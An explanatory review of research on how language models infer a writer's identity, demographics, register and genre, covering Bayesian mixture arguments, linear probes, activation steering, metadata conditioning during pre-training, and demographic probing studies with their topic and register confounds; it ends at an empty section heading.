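# How language models represent a writer's identity, demographics and genre

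## Writers, documents and model activations

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on text such as books, news articles, forum threads and code. The model receives no information about who wrote a document beyond what the document states. But people of different ages, regions and professions write differently, and genres such as sermons and lab reports differ too. Researchers in linguistics and machine learning have asked whether language models detect these differences and whether the models' answers depend on them. If they do, two people who ask a chatbot the same question in different dialects may get different answers.

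### Traces of the writer in text

Take an invented letter:

> Dear Dr Osei,
>
> I have, I am rather ashamed to say, lost the tablets you gave me on Tuesday. My grandson, who is nineteen, thinks he binned them. Could you possibly send another prescription?
>
> Yours sincerely,
>
> M. Hale

Most readers will picture someone British and no longer young, because "tablets" and "binned" are more common in Britain than in America and people with nineteen-year-old grandsons are rarely under fifty. The writer also knows how to address a professional in writing.

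Linguists have a general explanation for such traces. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) attribute variation in language to the social background of the people who produce it (dialect), the situation in which they produce it (register) and the time when they produce it (period). They argue that any group or situation a society recognises tends to develop its own patterns, if only because some words matter more to that group than to others. The boundaries are often gradual, as between neighbouring regional dialects. Schooling affects writing more directly. Biber and Conrad point out in *Register, Genre, and Style* that people learn conversation without lessons but usually need teaching to write a persuasive essay, a lab report or the prose of a particular profession, so a competent lab report is some evidence of education.

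Cues in a text are only some evidence of the writer's age or gender. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers and reviewed earlier studies, which reported, for example, that older people refer to themselves less often and that men use more articles ("a", "the"). These are differences between averages, and some change with the setting. Several studies found that women use more emoticons than men, but a study of 100 teenage bloggers found the reverse.

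An online game gives a sense of how far the groups overlap. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) asked thousands of players to guess the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets per user. An average of 210 players judged each user. The majority guess about sex was right for 84% of users, compared with about 50% by chance. Individual players who made at least seven guesses averaged 71%, and a simple classifier based on word counts was right for 69% of users. The majority and the classifier were both wrong for 21 of the 200 users. For example, 77% of players took a 16-year-old boy for a girl. His tweets were full of hearts and affectionate nonsense, and he mostly talked with female friends, so he may have adapted his language to theirs. Players were almost evenly split on a 40-year-old woman who tweeted about politics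 and falling flat on her face.

The exact rates come from short samples of Dutch tweets, and longer texts might allow better guesses. But when Nguyen and colleagues plotted how many players guessed that each user was a man, the results for male and female users overlapped considerably. They conclude that language reflects the identity a person presents in a given setting, which need not match the sex recorded at birth. The same overlap affects a language model that has only the text.

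### Style, register and genre

Some features of a text come from the writer and others from the situation in which it was written. Biber and Conrad distinguish the two by asking how often a feature occurs and what purpose it serves.

*Register* concerns features that occur throughout a text because they suit its situation. Hale's letter has "I", "you" and a question because Hale is asking a particular person for something, and almost anyone making that request would need them. *Genre* concerns the conventions that structure a complete document of a certain type. These may appear only once, often at the beginning or end. For example, "Dear Dr Osei" and "Yours sincerely" mark this as a letter. *Style* concerns features that recur without the situation requiring them and that reflect the preferences of an author or a period. "Rather", "possibly" and the apologetic interruption in the first sentence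 may be Hale's style, but one letter isn't enough to tell, because anyone embarrassed in front of a doctor might hedge in the same way. Finding the same features in Hale's postcards and complaints to the council would be much stronger evidence.

Few registers have words that appear in no other register. Conversation and news reports both contain pronouns and nouns, but conversation has more pronouns and fewer nouns. Identifying a register therefore depends on relative frequencies, as does guessing a writer's age.

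Researchers in different fields use these terms differently. Yang and Carpuat (2025) observe in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* that computer scientists who work on language often apply "style" to formality or even to positive and negative sentiment. Yang and Carpuat regard formality as closer to register and sentiment as closer to content. It helps to keep the narrower meanings: style for a person's habits, register for the fit between language and situation, and genre for the conventional type of document.

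The same measurable features can reveal both who wrote a text and the occasion for writing it. In *Neurobiber*, Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a tool that marks which of 96 linguistic features a text contains, such as types of pronoun and passive constructions. In web documents, these features separated interactive writing, such as forum discussions, from informational writing, such as encyclopedia articles. Alkiek and colleagues then used the same features in a classifier that judged whether one person had written both texts in a pair. Many of the texts were fan fiction. The classifier scored 0.77 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.50 and perfection is 1. A neural network they trained specifically to compare texts scored 0.78. So what looks like a difference between two writers may be a difference of register, if one was writing reviews and the other emails.

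### Base models and chat assistants

During pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a model computes probabilities for the next token from the beginning of a document. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

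A model with only this training is a *base model*, which continues documents. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the prompt for simulating a Reddit user consists of the thread's title and the earlier posts, each labelled with its author, followed by the label of the person who is to post next. The prompt contains no instruction, and the model continues the text from the last label.

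A *chat assistant* is usually a base model with further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and a character named the Assistant, have the model complete the Assistant's turns, and adjust its parameters to favour helpful and accurate replies over harmful ones. The model still receives the dialogue as a single text. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), this text contains a system message identifying the model, then the user's question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model generates the tokens after that marker, much as a base model would continue a letter.

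If a base model distinguishes young writers from old ones, training it to predict text was enough to produce that ability. In a chat assistant, the developers' later training may have strengthened or weakened the ability, or changed how the model uses it.

### Inside the model

Most current language models are *transformers*, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector. Each layer then computes two updates. Its attention component brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result at each position separately. The model adds both updates to the vector already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

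h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

where ℓ is the number of the layer. This running vector is the *residual stream*. At any layer it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Its value at one layer for one token is an *activation*, although researchers also use that word for other intermediate numbers in the network.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is modest in size, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in each layer. Hale's letter is about fifty tokens long, so a single pass over it would produce about 6.5 million numbers in the residual stream.

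An activation also depends on its token's position, because information in models of this kind flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "Dear" cannot reflect the grandson, whom Hale mentions later, but the activation at the last token can reflect the entire letter. The model also computes the probabilities for the next token at this last position. Researchers therefore often look there to study what information a model has extracted from a whole text.

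### Probes and steering

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input; *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. To build one for age, a researcher collects texts by writers of known age, runs the model on them, saves the activations from a chosen layer and fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and p is the probability that the writer is, say, over fifty. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any total z into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for the older writers and low for the younger ones. The researcher then checks the probe on texts not used in the fitting.

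Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the probe has weights w = (1.5, −1) and bias b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives about an 82% probability that the writer is over fifty.

*Steering* changes the activation while the model is running and leaves the model's parameters alone:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is a direction, and the number α sets how far to move along it. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. They can also use a probe's weights. With v = w and α = −1, the activation above becomes h' = (2, 1) − (1.5, −1) = (0.5, 2), and the probe's estimate drops to about 0.15. This drop follows from the arithmetic alone. To learn about the model, researchers let the remaining layers process the altered vector and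 check whether the text changes, for instance whether a letter that would have ended with "Yours sincerely" now ends with "thanks!!".

A probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a property from the activations, but a successful probe does not establish that the model uses that property. Steering tests whether moving the activations in a given direction changes the output. If it does, that is evidence of causal influence, but Barez and colleagues caution that one vector may shift several properties at once. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of steering also depends on the text the model is processing.

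### Four people in one conversation

Suppose the receptionist at Dr Osei's practice pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a reply in the voice of a gruff army surgeon. Hale is the *writer* of the letter. The receptionist is the *user* of the chatbot, and also the writer of the request above the letter. The surgeon is a *character* the model is asked to play. The grandson is a *mentioned person*. A probe for age might pick up the age of any of them, and an estimate of "about nineteen" would be right for the grandson but far too low for Hale.

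The Assistant that people talk to when they use a chatbot is a character. Marks and colleagues distinguish it from the language model that generates its lines, much as one distinguishes a character in a novel from the novelist. They also give an example without a user, in which a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. They argue that continuing the story well requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want, and also modeling the writer, who is implied but never mentioned in the story.

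Models do not always represent these people in obviously different ways. *Slot Machines* (2026) applied probes to conversations that described several people. When the user or the assistant described themselves, the models represented those traits in mostly the same way as the traits of third parties. This finding concerns traits stated in words, so it doesn't show how a model represents an age that only the writer's habits suggest. Still, it is a reason to be careful about calling a direction in the activations "the user's age", because the direction might represent the age of whoever is under discussion.

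There is more sign of separation for characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations when it answered as the Assistant, played an assigned role, and narrated a character in a story. They broke the activations down into a large set of components, called features. A core of features associated with the Assistant was present in the assigned roles but not in the story characters. A surgeon the model plays and a surgeon in a story it tells are therefore not interchangeable in an experiment, even if their lines are identical.

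*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares activations for the same message when it appears as the assistant's turn, the user's turn and a system message, so differences in wording cannot explain the result. In everyday chats, users normally write their own turns, so it is easy to treat the user and the writer as the same person. The two differ when a turn contains a pasted letter, a translated question or an email that a colleague drafted.

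## Why predicting text could require inferring its source

Training documents rarely describe their writers, but there is reason to expect a base model to infer who is writing. People who differ in one word choice tend to differ in others, so a better guess about the writer improves the model's prediction of the next word.

### A weighted average over writers

Suppose the training documents come from several types of writer, with one writer per document. The best possible prediction of the next word is then

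p(next | text) = Σ p(next | writer, text) p(writer | text)

The sum runs over the types of writer. The term p(next | writer, text) is the probability that a writer of one type would continue the text with a given word, and p(writer | text) is the probability that the text so far came from that type. The prediction is an average over these types, each weighted by its probability given the text.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Half the writers are British and half are American. At any given word, a British writer uses "whilst" with probability 0.004 and an American with probability 0.001. After one "whilst", Bayes' rule gives

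p(British | one "whilst") = (0.5 × 0.004) / (0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.8

If the uses are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four. Two uses therefore give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

Now the next word must be either "colour" or "color". British writers choose "colour" with probability 0.9 and Americans with probability 0.05. With no evidence about the writer, the formula gives "colour" a probability of 0.475. After one "whilst" it gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and after two it gives 0.85. "Whilst" raises the probability of "colour" only because both words are more common among British writers.

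The absence of a word is also evidence, though weak. A hundred words without "whilst" multiply the odds that the writer is British by about 0.74, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.43. The assumption of independence overstates the evidence from repeated words. Anyone who has just written "whilst" is probably more likely to write it again, so in real text a second use would be weaker evidence than the first.

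Training favours predictors that take account of such cues. The usual measure of error, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After one "whilst", a predictor that ignored the cue and stayed at 0.475 would have an average loss of 1.04 bits on the choice between "colour" and "color", compared with 0.84 bits for the weighted average. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the expected loss at each position is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones given everything before that position. A model that comes close to this minimum must therefore adapt to its context, whatever its architecture.

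The hidden variable in the formula can be something other than a writer. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of average to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their hidden variable is a "concept" that holds for a whole document. For example, short biographies on Wikipedia tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has identified this pattern will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". This concept is closer to a genre than to a person. Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits its training distribution exactly, which no real model does.

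### The same numbers without a writer

A table of word correlations could produce identical predictions. It would list the probability of "colour" after zero, one and two uses of "whilst" (0.475, 0.73 and 0.85), with no entry for nationality. Nobody could tell from these predictions alone whether a program had estimated the writer's nationality or looked up the table.

Statisticians can describe the relationship between distant words in a text in two ways. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. Either the word "bar" affects the probabilities of words much later in the document, or the document has a hidden context that affects all its words. The paper adopts the hidden context as a modelling assumption.

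*Deep de Finetti* (2023) applies a theorem about sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of their items. Predicting such a sequence is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden variable. Word order matters in language, so the paper, which focuses on topics, suggests only that the theorem may hold approximately for some aspects of text. Even where the theorem applies, it does not explain how a program arrives at its predictions.

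The better argument for an internal estimate is that it takes less storage than a table covering every combination of cues. Twenty cues, each either present or absent, can occur in more than a million combinations, and the table would need an entry for each combination paired with each word whose probability depends on the writer. If there are only two types of writer, a single number can summarize all the cues: the odds that the writer is one type rather than the other. Riechers and colleagues make the general point that a predictor can treat two pasts as the same if they lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. Matching probabilities for the next word are not enough, because British and American writers may be equally likely to write "the" next and still differ over "colour" three sentences later.

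A program can compute these odds without anything that looks like reasoning about a person. On a logarithmic scale, each "whilst" adds ln 4, or about 1.39, and sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8. A linear probe uses the same arithmetic, so in this simple case a weighted count of British-sounding words is an estimate of the writer's nationality. A program with such an estimate would use that one number to adjust "colour", "lift", "flat" and many other words, whereas a program with tables would treat each word separately. Whether the activations of real language models contain such a shared estimate is an empirical question.

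### Small transformers with known sources

Researchers can compute the ideal prediction for data they generate themselves, but not for real text, because nobody knows all the types of writer and their habits. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) computed it for generated data and compared it with the predictions of small transformers.

One of Feder and Urbanke's experiments closely resembles the example of the two nationalities. Each training sequence recorded tosses of a coin that came up 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The two kinds of coin were equally common, and the sequences had no labels. They trained another model on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, then tested both models on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the model trained on only two kinds of coin was 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the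 two ideal predictors. In a harder experiment, each sequence came from one of three families of sources with 64 symbols, again without labels. The ideal predictor averages over the three families, and after four symbols the larger models' loss was within about 0.005 bits of the ideal predictor's.

Feder and Urbanke also tested what happens when the source changes partway through a sequence. The ideal predictor for the training data assumes that one source produced the whole sequence, so its loss jumps at the change and then declines gradually. The transformers' loss did the same. A similar change occurs when a receptionist writes a request and then pastes in a letter. A model that assumed a single writer would carry its estimate of the receptionist over into the letter. But web pages are full of quotations and replies, so a language model has many chances to learn that the writer can change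 partway through a text.

These networks had at most 26 million parameters, and their data had far less structure than language. Feder and Urbanke also note that matching the ideal loss does not show that a network computes a posterior.

### What Andreas claims about the agent behind a text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, extends the argument to what writers believe and want. He claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations affect the text the model generates, as a person's intentions affect what they write. In one of his examples, a text argues that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers believe this, but a plausible continuation has to fit the other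 beliefs of someone who does.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an artificial encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors wrote propositions from one set, B-type authors from another, and O-type authors from both, even where the sets conflicted. Each article consisted of ten propositions by one author and did not identify the author's type. Andreas trained an LSTM, a kind of neural network that was common before transformers, on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. When he started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time.

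The probe's 98% accuracy is less impressive given how much the words alone reveal. Suppose that each token is one proposition and that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. An O-type author would then draw all five propositions from a single set in only one article out of 16, so checking which sets the propositions came from would identify the author correctly about 98% of the time. The probe therefore shows that the network retained the information, but the intervention on the starting activation is better evidence that the network used it.

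For models trained on real text, Andreas relies on earlier experiments:

- Radford and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The value of a single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that value high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews that the network generated.
- Li and colleagues (2021) recovered the states of objects in stories and laboratory instructions from a model's activations, with up to 97% accuracy. After they edited the activations to make a full beaker empty, the model no longer generated instructions to pour it out.
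- Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. The figure was 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories.

The review experiment bears most directly on the writer, because sentiment is part of what a reviewer intends to convey. The beaker experiment concerns the world the text describes. The professor prompt is harder to interpret because it also contained examples of truthful answers, and the models may have relied on those examples rather than on any inference about the professor. None of the experiments concerns a writer's age, education or nationality.

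Andreas argues only that language models can model agents in what he calls a narrow sense. They can predict how an agent's observations, internal states and utterances are related, and in some contexts they can simulate such an agent. He does not conclude that the model as a whole has the agent's beliefs. The encyclopedia network, for example, produces articles that contradict each other because it was trained on text by authors who disagree. He also found no general representations of beliefs or intentions in the models of the time, only "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

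Andreas also describes failures. He gave GPT-3, then a leading model, a sentence by someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model added that their mother always made it for them when they were a child. Both sentences are grammatical, but no coherent author would write both. He attributes such errors to a failure either to infer the author's state or to use it.

### Web addresses as labels

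Andreas suggested that models might improve if even a few training documents came with information about their authors' beliefs and goals. Web pages don't come with this information, but they do have addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each document for the first 90% of training. They left the address out of the loss calculation. They used plain documents for the last 10%, because a model that saw addresses throughout training performed badly without them.

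Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens in this way. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model that had the same amount of training without addresses. Training without addresses took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so including them reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers had the resources for only one run per setting, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

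The addresses did not have to be readable. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a fixed random string, the average was still 56.7%, even though the string showed only which documents belonged together, not what a source such as Wikipedia is. Short descriptions of each document's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave a lower average, 56.2%, probably because it puts too many unrelated documents in one group. So the gain seems to come from grouping documents by source or topic. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or may form better-organised representations of the collection.

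An address can also change the output of the finished model. On a test of common sense, without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7%. Beginning the prompt with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com raised the score to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Beginning with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely. Gao and colleagues also invented an address for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, which raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses raised the ordinary model's score by only 0.1 points. Since the model had presumably never seen documents from these invented sites, it must have used the words in their names.

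These experiments show that models can learn to use a label for a text's source, but they don't show which aspects of the source the models use. The label identifies a website, which may not correspond to a single writer or genre. Wikipedia has many writers and one dominant genre, while a personal blog may have one writer and several genres.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, studied an attribute closer to the writer, the country where a news article was published. They trained models on news articles with or without labels at the top giving the web address, country and continent. They asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and measured how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. At one billion parameters, the rate was 7.78% with labels and 6.04% without.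 At three billion, it was 24.13% and 21.36%. The labels helped a little, but the larger unlabelled model did much better than either of the smaller ones, so models learn a good deal from ordinary text about which facts belong to which country.

Developers have since used such labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose training documents began with labels for their content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these labels.

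### Artificial grammars

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labelling training sequences with their source can make a model worse at recognising sources for itself. They generated the sequences from artificial grammars, so they knew the source of each one.

Each sequence begins as one symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and so on for five levels. Each level has two sets of rules, and a random choice between them applies to the whole sequence. These five choices give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The grammar is like a writer in that it stays the same throughout a document and influences every symbol, but the model receives only the final symbols.

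Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on these sequences. They trained one model without labels. For the others, half of the training sequences began with labels that revealed the choices at one, three or all five levels. The remaining sequences began with uninformative placeholders, as did every sequence in the main tests.

Linear probes then tried to recover the grammar from the activations. After five symbols, the probes on models trained with three or five labels performed at about chance level, while those on the model without labels did clearly better. Most of the gap had disappeared after 50 or 100 symbols. The models' ability to complete a sequence grammatically followed a similar pattern:

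| Levels labelled in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with three or five labels almost always failed when given five symbols. When given 25 or 50 symbols, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, and the model with three labels did slightly better.

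To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues write the prediction as another weighted average:

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(continuation | prompt, label) p(label | prompt)

Starting a training sequence with its label trains the model to use the label but not to infer it. In the earlier example, a model given "British" at the top of a page doesn't need to infer the label from "whilst". It therefore gets better at the first factor in the sum and worse at the second. A long prompt contains enough cues that even a poorly trained estimate of the label will be right, and the model can then benefit from what it learned about each grammar.

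The losses do not fully fit this explanation. Supplying the labels during testing lowered the loss substantially, so the grammar clearly matters for prediction. But when tested without labels, all the models had almost the same loss. At position 5 it was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the model trained with all five, even though the probe could barely recover the grammar from the latter's activations. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the gains and losses from labelling cancel out, but it would be surprising if they cancelled so exactly at every position. Perhaps the next symbol at position 5 depends little on the grammar, or perhaps the model uses information that a linear probe misses. In either case, two models can predict the next symbol equally well even when a probe recovers much less about the source from one than from the other.

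Experiments on real web pages partly match the results from the grammars. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that web addresses helped when the test prompt contained five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%) but made little difference when it contained none (46.9% against 46.7%). As in the grammars, the benefit appeared with longer prompts, but web addresses did no comparable harm with short ones. Broad labels for quality, topic and format brought no clear gain.

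In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later obtained gains from finer labels and used probes to examine their effect. One probe predicted which of 13 authors had written an article in the *Guardian*, a British newspaper. Its accuracy was lowest for the model trained without any labels, which seems to contradict the result with grammars. But the probe used the activation at the hundredth token, or at the last token of shorter articles, and by that length most of the gap in the artificial grammars had closed. The probe was also a small neural network, so it could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. Journalists often write about particular subjects, so the probe may have recognised some authors by their topics as well as their style.

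## Probing text for the writer's age, gender, education, nationality and dialect

In the artificial grammars, every sequence had a known source, and the sources differed only in their rules. Real writers differ in many ways at once, so a probe that separates young writers from old ones may succeed because the model represents age, or because the two groups wrote about different topics.

### Reviews and social media posts

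In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) trained probes for gender and age on the activations of pre-trained models. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. Trustpilot reviewers had stated their own gender and age, and the age probe was trained to distinguish those under 35 from those over 45. Posts from Reddit, Facebook and the fitness site Fitocracy came with only the author's gender. One set of Facebook posts was by members of the US Congress and another by other public figures. Each source had separate probes, so differences between the websites could not explain a score.

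The models were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which learn mainly by filling in or checking words inside a text. Their activations at each token can reflect the words on both sides of it. Lauscher and colleagues averaged the activations across all the tokens in a text and trained a small two-layer neural network to predict the attribute from that average.

A flexible probe may learn a task largely by itself, so they also used minimum description length probing. This method trains the probe on a tiny portion of the data, measures the loss on the next portion, and repeats this with increasingly large portions. The sum of these losses is roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If an attribute is easy to extract, the probe learns it from few examples and the sum stays small. The two methods gave similar results.

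The probes' scores depended heavily on the source of the text. The gender probe for RoBERTa large had an F1 score of 81% on posts by public figures and 57% on posts by members of Congress. (F1 falls both when a classifier misses members of a group and when it wrongly includes others.) Lauscher and colleagues suggest that a writer's gender shows less in formal settings.

Stronger models did not always do better. DeBERTa v3 large beats RoBERTa large by about seven points on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, but RoBERTa large encoded age and gender at least as well. More training data did help. Lauscher and colleagues compared small RoBERTa-style models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words with RoBERTa base, which was trained on about 30 billion. Each tenfold increase up to 1 billion words raised the average score by less than three points, and the step to 30 billion raised it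 by 8.6. The smaller models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training data also included news and web pages, so the kind of text may matter as much as the amount.

Probes for the writer's traits tended to score slightly better on higher layers, but the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In DeBERTa v3 base, the lower layers were often better. Scores for grammaticality changed much more from layer to layer, so information about the writer seems to be more evenly spread across layers than information about grammaticality. Further training on tasks such as sentiment analysis sometimes reduced the information about the writer in the last five to ten layers of RoBERTa large.

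### Topics and repeated authors

Lauscher and colleagues describe using 80% of the posts for training and the rest for validation and testing, but do not mention keeping each person's posts together. Public figures post often, so the same person's posts could be in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn that posts about a particular singer's tour come from a woman, which would raise its score without any general knowledge of how women write. Members of Congress also post repeatedly, and the probe did poorly on them, so repeated authors do not guarantee a high score. But members of Congress write about much the same subjects, which may make them harder to recognize individually than other public figures, whose occupations may be very different.

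Probes did much worse in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), which used real people's conversations and a stricter split that kept all of a participant's conversations on the same side. The data came from two collections of chatbot conversations whose participants had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes. Linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best F1 scores were around 70% with two equally common groups and around 40% with the full range of groups. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

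Even these modest scores may come partly from subject matter. Participants in PRISM, one of the collections, chose what to talk about, sometimes within a broad instruction such as picking something controversial. Younger people talked more about job searches, and older people more about elections and climate change. Women asked more about recipes and holiday planning, and men asked more about sport, music and machine learning. Users in the Americas were more likely to discuss abortion.

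Topic is real evidence about a writer, and a model could use it to estimate age, as a human reader does. But a probe can predict age from the topic alone, whether or not the model has estimated the writer's age. If job searches and youth go together in the probe's training data, the activation it reads may represent only "this conversation is about finding a job". To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could balance the topics across age groups or test the probe on topics that were not in its training data.

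Register can also confound a probe for age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formal writing and older authors often go together in natural data. A probe trained to detect age may therefore detect formality instead, in which case it would assign a seventeen-year-old's scholarship application to an older age group.

### What the words alone reveal

A *surface baseline* helps to put a probe's score in context. It measures how well a simple classifier predicts the same attribute from the words, without the language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor and combines it with a ceiling, the best score that anyone could reach with the full text:

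share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the guessing game with Dutch tweets, word counts correctly predicted the sex of 69% of the users, and the players' majority guess was right for 84%. If a probe on a language model reached 75%, and the players' 84% were the ceiling, the probe would have closed 6 of the 15 percentage points between word counts and the ceiling, or 40%. With a ceiling of 100%, which is probably unrealistic for tweets, the share drops to 19%. The players' score is only an estimate of the ceiling, since a better reader might exist.

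A model's activations cannot contain more information about the writer than its input text. A probe that outperforms a simple text classifier therefore shows that the model has combined the cues in the text in a way that the classifier did not, but if the two perform equally well, it remains unclear whether the model has done this. Garg found that counts of short word sequences predicted chatbot users' attributes about as well as the published probes did, and concluded that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation.

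The choice of simple classifier matters too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed for authorship rather than demographics, used four: one based on short character sequences, one on single words and word pairs, one on 14 statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and one on the average of the token vectors before the first layer. It also held out whole groups of texts from the same source. Few of the probes for age, gender or dialect have comparable checks.

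### Averaged tokens or the last one

Neplenbroek and colleagues probed the activation at the last token, while Lauscher and colleagues averaged over all tokens. A comparison of the two approaches suggests that averaging usually works better for properties of the writer, though that comparison covered moods and feelings rather than demographics.

Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) used two collections of essays in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*. In one, 120 service workers in the United States wrote about how they were feeling, up to three times a day over two-week periods, and rated their own mood for valence (how positive it was) and arousal (how energetic). In the other, 180 people responded to news articles, and the scores measured empathy and distress. A linear model predicted the ratings and scores from language-model activations, and no writer appeared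 in both the training and the test data.

Unlike the other models, HaRT carries a vector for the author, called the *user state*, from one block of a person's writing to the next and uses it when predicting words. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual scores (1 would be perfect), first for single essays and then for each person's average.

| Model | Activation used | Single essays | Each person's average |
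|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Last token | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 | Average of all tokens | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HaRT | Last token | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| HaRT | Average of all tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HaRT | User state alone | – | 0.38 |

Averaging over tokens made the largest difference for GPT-2 when the aim was to describe a person across many essays. On single essays, however, RoBERTa did slightly better with a special summary token at the start of the text (0.59) than with the average (0.58). Soni and colleagues compared only the last two layers, which gave similar results for averaged tokens. For the last token and the summary token, the final layer was usually better.

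The user state described the author poorly on its own, contrary to what Soni and colleagues had expected. It was useful for its effect on the tokens. HaRT's averaged tokens scored 0.60 for each person's average, compared with 0.53 for GPT-2's. The gain came from arousal (0.35 against 0.18) and empathy (0.67 against 0.52), while GPT-2 was slightly ahead on valence and distress.

People who write about how they feel often name the feeling, so a model may achieve a high correlation for valence without inferring much about the writer. An essay about a bad shift at a restaurant is much less likely to state the writer's age than the writer's feelings.

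### Invented authors

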